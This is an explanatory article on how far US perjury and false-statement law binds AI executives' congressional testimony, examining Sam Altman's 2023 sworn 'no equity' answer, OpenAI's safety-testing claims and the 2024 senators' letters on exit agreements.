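# Holding AI lab executives to what they told Congress

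## What testimony to Congress binds a witness to

Since 2023, the heads of AI companies have appeared before committees of the US Congress to describe their products, predict what the technology will do and propose rules for it. Senators, watchdog groups, reporters and opposing lawyers have since compared those statements with what the companies did. The best documented comparisons concern the testimony that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave under oath to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Testifying under oath binds a witness less than one might think, and how much depends on where in the record a statement appears, what question it answered, and whether it described something or only promised it.

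Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut called the hearing as chair of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, working with Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior minority-party member. Blumenthal opened with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by a software clone of his voice. He described the session as the first in a series meant to write the rules of AI. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI systems. Before they spoke, Blumenthal said that the Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses and asked them to stand and raise their right hands. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), has a bracketed note that the witnesses were sworn in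 but does not give the wording of the oath.

### What the oath covered

Altman's words entered the record in three ways. His spoken opening remarks and his replies to senators were sworn testimony. He also submitted a prepared statement, a written text that is usually longer than what the witness reads aloud. After the hearing, he answered questions for the record, which members send in writing and the committee prints with the transcript. His replies to four senators, in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), are dated June 22, 37 days after the hearing.

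The oath clearly covers Altman's spoken testimony. It may also cover his prepared statement, since a witness can swear that written testimony he has signed is true, but the transcript omits the wording that would show whether Altman did so. His June answers, which he addressed to the hearing clerk, contain neither an oath nor a declaration under penalty of perjury, which would give an unsworn document the same legal force as a sworn one.

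Two years later, on May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee. In the committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the chair, Ted Cruz, introduces four witnesses and then gives Altman the floor. The transcript shows no oath between the introductions and Altman's testimony, the point at which the Judiciary subcommittee had administered one.

That is not unusual. Many committees leave swearing-in to the chair, while others require it, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). The Commerce Committee had the power to swear in witnesses. Under the U.S. Code's *Oaths to witnesses* (2024), a committee chair or any other member of the chamber can do so. But perjury requires an oath, so judging by the record of that hearing's opening, anyone who wanted to prosecute a false answer from 2025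 would need another law.

### Perjury and the false-statement offence

Under section 1621 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Perjury* (2024), a witness commits perjury by stating under oath something material that they do not believe to be true. A prosecutor has to prove each of these elements.

Perjury requires an oath administered by someone with legal authority, before a "competent tribunal". For a committee, that means a quorum must be in the room when the witness makes the false statement, though nearly all Senate committees set that quorum at a single senator. Under an old common-law rule, the government must prove the statement false with two independent witnesses, or with one witness and corroborating evidence. The witness must also have meant to testify falsely, so confusion or a bad memory is a defence. The falsehood must be material, which the Congressional Research Service's *False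 Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains as capable of influencing the body that hears it. A falsehood can be material even if nobody believed it. A witness who later takes the statement back has still committed the crime, although an immediate correction may show that they did not intend to deceive.

The false-statement offence, section 1001 of the same title, does not require an oath. This section of the U.S. Code, *Statements or entries generally*, applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a false statement, uses a false document or conceals a material fact in a matter within the jurisdiction of any of the three branches of government. For concealment, courts require that the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. An executive usually has no such duty to volunteer an awkward fact that no senator asked about. The maximum prison term is normally five years, the same as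 for perjury.

For statements to Congress, though, the offence has limits that perjury does not. In 1995 the Supreme Court overturned decades of precedent on false statements to the courts and the legislature, and in 1996 Congress rewrote the section so that prosecutors could again charge people for making them. According to the Justice Department, the new text covers only two kinds of congressional business: administrative matters, such as payments and required filings, and "any investigation or review" under a committee's authority.

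The section applies only to an investigation or review, and it is debatable whether the May 2023 hearing was either. The Congressional Research Service reads the section broadly. It treats wilfully false testimony as a crime even when unsworn, and says the section would appear to cover interviews with committee staff. A defence lawyer could answer that senators gathering ideas for a bill are not investigating or reviewing anything. This dispute matters a great deal for Altman's written answers, and for his 2025 testimony if nobody swore him in. It hardly affects his spoken answers in 2023, because the perjury statute covers them anyway.

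A third law makes it a crime to "corruptly" obstruct a committee's inquiry, and the definition of "corruptly" covers misleading statements as well as false ones. The witness must have an improper purpose, and there must again be an inquiry or investigation to obstruct.

Prosecutors generally have five years to bring any of these charges. That period ends in May 2028 for the sworn answers of May 16, 2023, and in June 2028 for the written answers.

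### Literal truth

The biggest obstacle to a perjury case is often the wording of the question. The leading authority is *Bronston v. United States* (1973), about a film producer whose company was in bankruptcy proceedings. At a hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied. That was also true, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, with deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000. The lawyer did not follow up, and a jury later convicted Bronston of perjury.

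The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction. The statute covers stating what one does not believe, and Chief Justice Warren Burger would not extend it to true statements that imply something the witness does not believe. He accepted that the answer may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade" and that a listener in casual conversation might well take it as a denial. But he reasoned that honest witnesses under pressure often give answers that miss the question, and that people would be afraid to testify if juries could convict on a guess about "intent to mislead". In his view, the remedy for an evasive answer is another question. "Precise questioning is imperative as a predicate for the offense of perjury," he wrote.

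This literal-truth defence has limits. The trial judge gave the example of a man who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times he went in, answers five. Burger doubted that this answer was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question it responds to. Bronston escaped because his answer did not respond to the question at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, a "fundamentally ambiguous" question cannot support a conviction for perjury or a false statement, but ordinary ambiguity does not automatically protect a witness who understood the question and answered it falsely.

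Burger's reasoning depends on a lawyer having time to press the witness. Senators often ask questions in turns of fixed length, so they may never ask a good follow-up. They can submit it in writing afterwards, which is probably the best use of questions for the record. But the more careful question may then get an unsworn answer, as it did in June 2023.

### Facts, practices, promises and opinions

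This law helps only if the statement was one that could be false. Suppose the chief executive of Larkfield, an invented AI company, is testifying.

"Larkfield has no customers in the defence industry" is a claim of present fact. It is true or false when the witness makes it, and a contract signed the month before would show that it was false. Claims about the past work the same way. Altman's answer that he had no equity in OpenAI was also a claim of fact.

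"Outside experts test every one of our models before release" describes company practice. This too can be false when spoken, if the company released even one untested model before the hearing. If it was true then, it remains a true account of that day even if Larkfield drops the testing the following spring. Whether such a statement is true can depend on words such as "every" and "generally". When Senator John Kennedy asked for a list of tests that a model must pass before deployment, Altman called his reply "a snapshot of our current approach" and wrote that OpenAI was constantly refining its process. Later changes to that process would not make his reply false, but one can still ask whether it was accurate in June 2023.

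"We will publish test results for every model we release next year" is a promise. If the results never appear, Larkfield has broken its word, but the testimony was not false unless the executive had already decided not to publish. In that case it was false because a promise also conveys a present intention. Proving the earlier decision would take evidence such as an email from the week before the hearing.

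An executive who tells Congress that it "should require audits of large data centres" is giving a policy opinion, and abandoning it a month later would not make the testimony false. OpenAI's call for licensing is an opinion of this sort. A witness could in theory commit perjury by stating an opinion he does not hold, because perjury depends on whether he believes what he says, but a prosecutor would have to rule out the possibility that he later changed his mind.

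Real answers mix descriptions of practice with opinions. In one reply to Kennedy, Altman described how OpenAI tested its models and reported the results, which is practice, and then supported licensing the most capable future models, which is opinion. Anyone checking that reply has to separate the two first.

### What members can do next

A member who doubts a statement has several ways to pursue it. Most of them compel nothing.

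| Step | What it can force | Can the minority party use it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions after a hearing | Nothing by itself | Yes |
| Oversight letter asking for information by a date | Nothing by itself | Yes |
| New hearing | Nothing, unless a subpoena backs the invitation | No, though it has a limited right to call witnesses at a hearing |
| Subpoena for testimony or documents | Compliance, if the chamber enforces it | No |
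| Criminal referral to the Justice Department | Nothing; the department decides | As a letter from members, yes; as a committee's act, no |
| Legislation | Legal duties, once enacted | It can introduce a bill but not pass one |

Members of both parties can submit written questions. Kennedy and Thom Tillis, two of the four senators whose questions Altman answered in June 2023, were in the minority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), individual members can seek voluntary cooperation from private persons, but only a committee or its chair can open an official investigation or issue a subpoena.

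According to the Congressional Research Service, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee are the only Senate panels that let a chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent. A Senate minority cannot demand documents from an AI company, but its ranking member can often stop the chair from acting alone to demand them. Under a separate statute, five members of the Homeland Security committee can request information, but only from federal agencies.

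The Senate can enforce a subpoena by asking a federal court to order compliance, or by certifying the refusal to a US attorney as criminal contempt, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. Enforcement is easier against company executives than against officials, because executives cannot invoke the president's privileges. In the 118th Congress (2023 to 2025), the Senate approved a civil action against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a hospital company. Criminal contempt still depends on the Justice Department, which claims discretion over whether to proceed. The department has the same discretion over a criminal referral for perjury, so a letter from two minority senators has the same legal force as a formal request from a full committee, even if the two differ in political weight.

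### Checking a statement

A researcher checking whether an executive's testimony was true should start from the official transcript, not a clip or a news summary, and copy out the question along with the answer. With Larkfield's claim about outside testing, for example, if the senator asked about "your models" and the executive answered about "our flagship models", *Bronston* may already settle whether the answer was perjury.

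The researcher next checks the start of the hearing, where the chair introduces the witnesses, to see whether the witness was under oath. It also matters whether the claim was spoken, came from the prepared statement or was sent weeks later in a written answer. The researcher then decides what kind of claim it was. A claim that outsiders test every model describes a practice, so it could have been false when it was made.

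Evidence of what the company did needs dates. A record that Larkfield released an untested model two months before the hearing contradicts the testimony. If the release came two months after the hearing, the record may show only that the practice changed later, unless other documents show that the company had dropped it before the hearing. Even a record of the earlier release does not prove perjury, because the executive may not have known about it.

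The company's reply comes last, and it can require the researcher to reread the testimony. If Larkfield answers that "release" meant release to the public, and that the untested model went only to a few business customers, the researcher needs to check whether the senator's question made that distinction.

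## The sworn answer that Altman had no equity in OpenAI

On May 16, 2023, Senator Kennedy asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and people laughed.

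According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Kennedy next asked Altman, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman replied, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy said, "Really?" and Altman said, "Yes." Kennedy called that interesting and told Altman to get a lawyer or an agent. Altman said he was doing this because he loved it, and Kennedy's turn ended there.

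Kennedy had asked about money in general, and Altman brought up equity himself. When Kennedy said "Really?", he was only giving Altman a chance to repeat the claim. Nobody asked whether Altman held a stake in OpenAI through a fund, although Blumenthal had introduced him that morning as a former president of Y Combinator, a firm that backs young companies in return for shares.

### What Altman held in May 2023

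Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, was among the first to challenge the answer. In December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Altman, Marcus wrote that the claim was "only half the truth" (quoted by the technology blogger Gruber, 2026). As far as Marcus knew, Altman had no direct equity, but he owned part of Y Combinator, which owned part of OpenAI. Marcus thought Altman should have disclosed this, and guessed that the indirect stake might be worth tens of millions of dollars.

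Altman's share of Y Combinator's holding is not public. Gruber put the whole holding at about 0.6 percent of OpenAI, relying on an unnamed source who knows several OpenAI investors. At OpenAI's spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the holding would be worth about $5.1 billion, and each 1 percent of it that belonged to Altman would be worth about $51 million. In spring 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at a little under $30 billion, 1 percent of a holding that size would have been worth less than $2 million. Y Combinator may have owned more than 0.6 percent then, because new share issues usually shrink an early investor's stake.

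Deposition testimony in a later lawsuit confirmed the Y Combinator interest, according to Rude Vulture, a small news site, and OpenAI's website also disclosed it. If the company first posted that notice before the hearing, Altman could hardly have been hiding the stake from the Senate, but a later posting would look more like a correction that nobody sent to Kennedy.

In February 2024, attention turned to Altman's legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to get started. "We have always intended for this to be temporary," the company said, adding that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. He had given up ownership by April 2024. Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, an unsigned online dossier, gives the fund's size as $175.25 million and contradicts OpenAI's account by crediting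 him with carried interest, a manager's share of the profits.

The Startup Fund did not make Altman's Senate answer false, because the fund was meant to own stakes in other companies. It is more relevant to what Altman told his own board. Rude Vulture describes deposition testimony that one director, Adam D'Angelo, heard questions about the fund at a gathering of entrepreneurs and investors and then asked his colleagues about it. The witness said, "We learned that Sam was the owner of the fund."

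Altman also had an interest in OpenAI through a fund run by the venture capital firm Sequoia. He later acknowledged the interest and sold it, according to the newsletter Creators' AI. Its size does not appear to be public. The date of the sale doesn't either, so it is uncertain whether he still had the interest on May 16, 2023.

In September 2024 OpenAI considered giving Altman 7 percent of the company. Fortune (2024) estimated that the stake could be worth more than $10 billion and mentioned his Senate answer alongside the plan. A grant in 2024 could not have made his 2023 answer false, and OpenAI seems never to have made it. Altman still had no direct equity in May 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

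### What the watchdogs made of it

The largest collection of complaints about Altman is *The OpenAI Files*, which two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published on June 18, 2025. They drew on more than 200 sources and grouped their concerns under restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. They said they had taken no money or direction from Musk, xAI or any other competitor of OpenAI.

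Creators' AI, in its summary of the report, contrasted the sworn answer with the Sequoia holding and left open whether the answer was technically perjury. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), left out the Senate answer, though the project's director, Sacha Haworth, did accuse Altman of having "repeatedly lied to board members, engaged in self-dealing". The watchdogs behind the report were mainly fighting OpenAI's plan to restructure and lift its caps on investors' profits, and Altman's answer to Kennedy was of little use for that. They largely compiled what others had reported, so their work is not independent evidence of what Altman owned.

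### The cross-examination in Musk v. Altman

On May 12, 2026, in a federal court in Oakland, a lawyer asked Altman the follow-up question. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, was suing Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned the organisation's charitable purpose. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Musk wanted the judge to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from the board and send more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Musk also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI argued that he was suing to damage a rival.

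Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, first asked Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" He then listed former colleagues who had called Altman dishonest. When he turned to the Senate hearing, he said Altman had not disclosed an interest in OpenAI held through a Y Combinator fund.

AIChief's *Sam Altman* gives the fullest account of what followed, but it is a rewrite of a TechCrunch report, so its quotations may not match the court record word for word. Altman accepted that he was a limited partner in the fund, an investor with no part in running it, and that this exposed him financially to OpenAI. He agreed that he had not mentioned it to the Senate. His explanation was that people understand what it means to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

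Molo had a point. Altman's explanation depends on what venture fund investors take for granted, but he was speaking to a senator who had just asked for plain English. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also reports that Altman confirmed the indirect interest, so the central concession does not depend on AIChief's wording.

After the cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers replied in general terms, filing a brief that accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. They also said he was attacking Altman's character because he had made little progress with Musk's claims. That may be fair about much of the questioning, but Altman had just confirmed the equity point under oath, so Musk's rivalry with OpenAI is little reason to doubt that the stake existed. The rivalry is a better reason to be cautious about Molo's suggestion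 that Altman had misled the Senate.

Musk lost the case (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). The jury's verdict was only advisory, and the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (Connecticut Public, 2026). The outcome seems to have depended on whether Musk had waited too long to sue. The Mendocino Voice's *Musk v. Altman* called that the least interesting of the important issues, and its headline said the trial ended "without answering its biggest questions". A decision about timing doesn't require a finding on what Altman told Kennedy, and there is no report that the court made one.

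### Was it perjury?

A prosecutor could easily prove that Altman was under oath and testifying to Congress. The dispute would be about whether his answer was false, whether he believed it and whether it was material.

A prosecutor arguing that the answer was false would point out that Altman said "no equity" without the word "direct", which later accounts of his holdings usually include. A senator who had just asked about money would take this to mean that Altman would not profit if OpenAI did well, when in fact he would profit through the fund. When Kennedy sounded surprised, Altman confirmed the claim instead of qualifying it. Altman also made a flat statement about himself, whereas Bronston had sidestepped the subject.

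The defence would first argue that someone at a start-up who says "I have equity" normally means that the company gave them shares or options. A limited partner owns part of a fund, and the fund owns the shares, which the partner can neither vote nor sell. Similarly, a teacher whose pension fund holds Apple stock can truthfully say that she owns no Apple shares. If "equity" meant only shares or options held directly, Altman's answer was true as worded and misled only by omission, and *Bronston* protects such an answer. Even if the word can also cover an interest held through a fund, the prosecutor would have to prove which meaning Altman had in mind.

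There is little evidence of what Altman believed when he answered. He had run Y Combinator for about five years and invested professionally, and in court he did not say that he had forgotten the fund. This suggests that he knew what he owned, but it does not prove that he thought of it as equity in OpenAI. His explanation in court was, in effect, that he did not. An email or disclosure form from before the hearing in which he called the interest "equity" would change the case considerably, but none has become public.

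Materiality is easier to prove. Altman was advising senators on how to regulate his own company, and a listener might trust such advice more from someone with no money at stake. Kennedy had also just asked whether Altman could administer the rules himself. The defence would call the exchange banter and say that every senator knew Altman ran the company. It would have a better argument if his stake turned out to be tiny.

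Altman's initial "No" to Kennedy may be harder to defend than the equity claim. The Star reported in 2026 that Forbes estimated his fortune at $4 billion, much of it from venture investments. If Kennedy was asking about all of Altman's income, a plain "No" looks doubtful, even if his fortune was smaller in 2023. But Kennedy asked right after Altman had mentioned his job, so Altman could reasonably have thought the question was about his pay.

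On the public evidence, a prosecutor probably could not prove that Altman believed the answer was false, and might not be able to prove that it was false. The answer was still misleading, and Altman could have avoided the dispute by adding "except through a Y Combinator fund".

### How earlier cases ended

Prosecutors rarely charge people with lying to Congress, even when they have better evidence than in this case. In a 2007 article in the *Quinnipiac Law Review*, the lawyer P.J. Meitl found only six people convicted since the 1940s of perjury or related offences for lying to Congress.

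A few more people have been convicted since. The baseball player Miguel Tejada pleaded guilty in 2009 to withholding information from congressional investigators. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to Congress about a plan for a Trump tower in Moscow. In 2019 a jury convicted Trump's associate Roger Stone of lying to the House Intelligence Committee, and Trump later pardoned him. Cohen and Stone had both written messages that contradicted what they told Congress, the kind of evidence missing in Altman's case.

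Other prosecutions failed. A jury acquitted the baseball pitcher Roger Clemens in 2012 of lying to Congress about drug use. A grand jury indicted the former FBI director James Comey in September 2025 over his 2020 Senate testimony, but a judge dismissed the case two months later because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful.

None of these newer defendants was an executive testifying about a company. In the best-known case of that kind, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath in April 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A member of Congress asked the Justice Department to investigate them for perjury. The department did so for years but charged none of them, partly because they had testified about their beliefs, which are hard to disprove. In 1999 the government instead sued the companies for civil racketeering, and in 2006 a federal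 judge ruled that they had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

In the Amazon case, company lawyer Nate Sutton told a House subcommittee under oath in July 2019 that Amazon did not use data on individual sellers to compete with them. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that employees had done so. In March 2022, members of the House Judiciary Committee from both parties asked the Justice Department to investigate Amazon and some of its executives for obstructing Congress. Amazon denied misleading anyone, and no charges followed. The committee had spent well over a year investigating Amazon and other technology firms. No congressional investigation of comparable length has looked at Altman's equity answer.

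### The House letter and the request to the SEC

Congress also questioned Altman's finances in 2026, but on other grounds. On May 8, four days before the cross-examination, James Comer (2026), the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to him about conflicts of interest. Comer was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to raise the value of companies they have a stake in. He cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. Altman had invested $375 million in Helion in 2021.

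Comer's letter did not mention the 2023 testimony. He asked OpenAI to provide, by May 22, a briefing on how it identifies and prevents conflicts, its past and present conflict-of-interest policies, and documents about the board committee that reviews them. No subpoena accompanied the letter. But because Comer described an investigation under his committee's authority, a knowingly false reply would fall more clearly under the false-statement offence than an unsworn answer at a general hearing. The documents could also show what Altman had told OpenAI about his fund holdings, and when.

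Altman testified at the trial that he had disclosed his conflicts and stepped back from decisions where appropriate. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, called him "forthright" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Altman confirmed in court that he owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, GeekWire reported. Molo also showed the jury a list of nine companies in Altman's portfolio that had done business with OpenAI.

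In the week of Altman's testimony, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. They wrote that Altman "has a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They also complained that because he held no direct equity, his own finances had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance, and they saw this as a reason to worry that he would favour the companies he did own. In 2023, Altman had presented his lack of equity as a sign that he was not in it for the money.

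OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering on June 8, so investors and reporters could not read its disclosures. On September 14 Altman put the offering on hold, saying that safety should come first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a prospectus, a reply to Comer or a criminal referral over the Senate answer.

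A prospectus might not settle the question of Altman's stake through Y Combinator. SEC rules require a company to list the shares its executives can vote or sell, and a passive partner in a fund can usually do neither. The company must also describe large transactions in which its executives have a material interest, so a prospectus would probably reveal more about Helion than about the stake that Altman did not mention to Kennedy.

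## Safety testing, whistleblowers and the senators' letters

Altman also told the Senate under oath how OpenAI tests its models. In his opening remarks on May 16, 2023, published the same day in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that before OpenAI releases "any new system," it tests the system extensively and brings in external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits. He added that the company had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, then its newest model. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he presented those months as a deliberate delay.

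The word "any" allows no exceptions. The closest thing to a known exception is a 2022 trial in India. Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in a new version of Bing there before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2024). Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke up.

That probably does not make the testimony false. Altman could answer that "release" meant GPT-4's public launch in March 2023. More than six months of evaluation before that launch would have begun by mid-September 2022, so people in India may have been using the model during the evaluation. The lack of approval also doesn't mean that the model hadn't been tested. Still, a senator listening to Altman would hardly have guessed that Microsoft's customers had used GPT-4 before the safety board approved it.

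"Independent audits" is a vaguer claim. OpenAI does use outside testers. OpenAI (2025) lists a network of external experts and names METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, as partners. But in a later account of its external testing, OpenAI says that assessors publish their more detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Financial auditors work to standards that their clients did not write, and AI testing had no agreed equivalent in 2023. Altman could call these reviews audits without lying, though his listeners may have pictured something stricter. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, complained more broadly in a 2024 Washington Post story, reprinted in the Sun Journal, that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that AI companies follow their own policies.

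### GPT-4o and the exit agreements

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, a year after the hearing. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety testing into a week to meet the launch date. In The Decoder's summary of the reporting, three sources described pressure on the safety team to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Another insider said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

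OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it conceded that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests said that staff had completed them all on a compressed schedule. OpenAI said in May 2024 that more than 70 external experts had helped to assess GPT-4o, and by the end of July it had told senators that it consulted more than 100.

The rushed launch of GPT-4o came after Altman's Senate testimony, so it doesn't contradict what he said. It could show that testing had since become less thorough, but comparing GPT-4's six months of testing with GPT-4o's one week is not quite fair, because the week seems to refer only to the catastrophic-risk tests.

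The same spring, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Anyone who criticised the company could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). OpenAI said in May that it would stop using and enforcing the terms. Under these agreements, the people who knew best whether OpenAI tested every system as Altman had testified would have risked losing their equity by contradicting him.

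In July, anonymous whistleblowers told the chair of the SEC that they had filed a complaint about OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had "made important changes to our departure process", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). The response addressed the non-disparagement terms but did not address whether the old contracts had been legal.

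### The first letter and the 20 percent pledge

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and four other senators wrote to Altman on July 22, 2024, with 12 questions to be answered by August 13 (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They relied on press reports, OpenAI's public promises and the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. In the seventh question, they asked whether OpenAI lets independent experts test its systems before release. Altman had already answered this under oath, but the letter did not mention the Senate hearing.

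Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31, almost two weeks early. He wrote that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except where the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other, NDTV reported. He also described an anonymous hotline for staff, the Integrity Line, and a board that would approve the release of models above a certain level of capability.

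Kwon was less forthcoming about money. The senators had asked whether OpenAI would give up other ways of punishing critics, such as barring them from tender offers, the organised sales in which employees of a private company can sell their shares. He answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. But a former employee who keeps her shares and cannot sell them may still hesitate to criticise the company.

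The senators' first question was whether OpenAI would honour its pledge of 20 percent of its computing power for safety research. OpenAI made that pledge in July 2023, about seven weeks after the hearing, so Altman's testimony could not have included it. The pledge came with the announcement of Superalignment, a team meant to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team was to get 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", to be used over four years. By the end of May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Fortune had reported that the company never delivered the computing power.

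Kwon wrote that OpenAI was keeping its commitment. He described it as covering AI safety generally, running over "a multi-year period" and having always applied to work across the company. The original announcement partly supports him, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also gave a narrower purpose, controlling superintelligent systems, and "AI safety" can include much ordinary product work.

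The phrase "to date" matters even more, because it ties the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that total has since grown tenfold, the pledge covers only 2 percent of the new one. Altman left the phrase out when he restated the pledge on social media on August 1, and NDTV reported Kwon's answer simply as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge as first worded. It does not seem to have published figures that would let outsiders check. Kwon's claim about what the company had always intended concerns past fact and could in principle be false, but he was not under oath, and the five senators were not writing for a committee.

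### Grassley, Warren and Trahan

Chuck Grassley of Iowa, then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, wrote to OpenAI on August 1 and asked for answers by August 15. Grassley (2024) relied on the SEC complaint and the Washington Post's reporting, not on testimony. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI twice in July and asked for records. He asked whether the company had rewritten its agreements, and requested copies. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and how many times employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities. If staff really had needed permission to talk to the government, OpenAI should have had a count of those requests.

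An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that its whistleblower policy protected the right to go to any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms "back in May", according to a Washington Post story that the Press Herald reprinted. Grassley's office said the company had not yet handed over the documents. Neither side appears to have published a fuller reply, so the numbers of requests and investigations remain unknown.

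Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote on August 8 and set a deadline of August 22. Of the three letters sent that summer, only theirs cites what Altman told the Senate. They quoted his prepared statement from 2023, in which he called it "vital" that AI companies test models internally and externally before release and publish the results. They pointed to a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of what OpenAI was doing.

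The passage the senators quoted is only a policy opinion. Their case would have been stronger if they had quoted Altman's sworn description of what OpenAI did before releasing "any new system."

Warren and Trahan asked for "a detailed accounting" of every occasion on which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and the answer could still have tested that description. They followed up on Kwon's letter by asking how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the employee handbook or the exit agreement prevailed if the two conflicted. They also asked about Altman's conflicts of interest, which the House Oversight Committee took up in 2026. No reply appears to be public.

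Some evidence about skipped reviews came from the trial in *Musk v. Altman*, where in May 2026 the jury watched a video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She said this was incorrect. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth at the time, she answered "no".

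Murati now runs a rival AI company, but she was testifying under oath about a conversation she had taken part in, so her account is better evidence than an anonymous quotation. It still does not contradict Altman's testimony, because the internal board and the outside experts were separate checks, and a model that skipped one could have gone through the other. A contradiction would also require the model to have been released before the hearing.

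### What changed, and why

OpenAI changed its practices in 2024, but the timing suggests that the senators' letters did not prompt most of the changes. By its own account, it opened the Integrity Line in March, four months before the first letter. It dropped the non-disparagement terms in May, within days of the Vox report, so press coverage is the more likely cause. In July it sent a second notice to current and former employees and updated its documents. The SEC complaint, the Post's stories and the Schatz letter all date from that month, and no public evidence separates their effects.

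It is less clear whether the letter secured access for government testers. Schatz and his colleagues asked OpenAI to commit to giving federal agencies its next major model before release. Kwon replied that the company was moving towards an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, and the institute announced a signed agreement on August 29. But Altman had written on August 1 that his team "has been working" on the deal, which suggests that talks had begun earlier, though the letter may have sped them up.

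The one clear result of the letters was Kwon's written account. It put on record the exception for mutual agreements and OpenAI's reading of the 20 percent pledge, and gave Warren and Trahan something specific to question.

### The whistleblower bill

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the whistleblowers who had gone to the SEC, told the Washington Post that the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the agreements' chilling effect. In September 2024, the subcommittee that had heard Altman invited people who had worked inside AI companies to testify. The witnesses included William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman in 2023 (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

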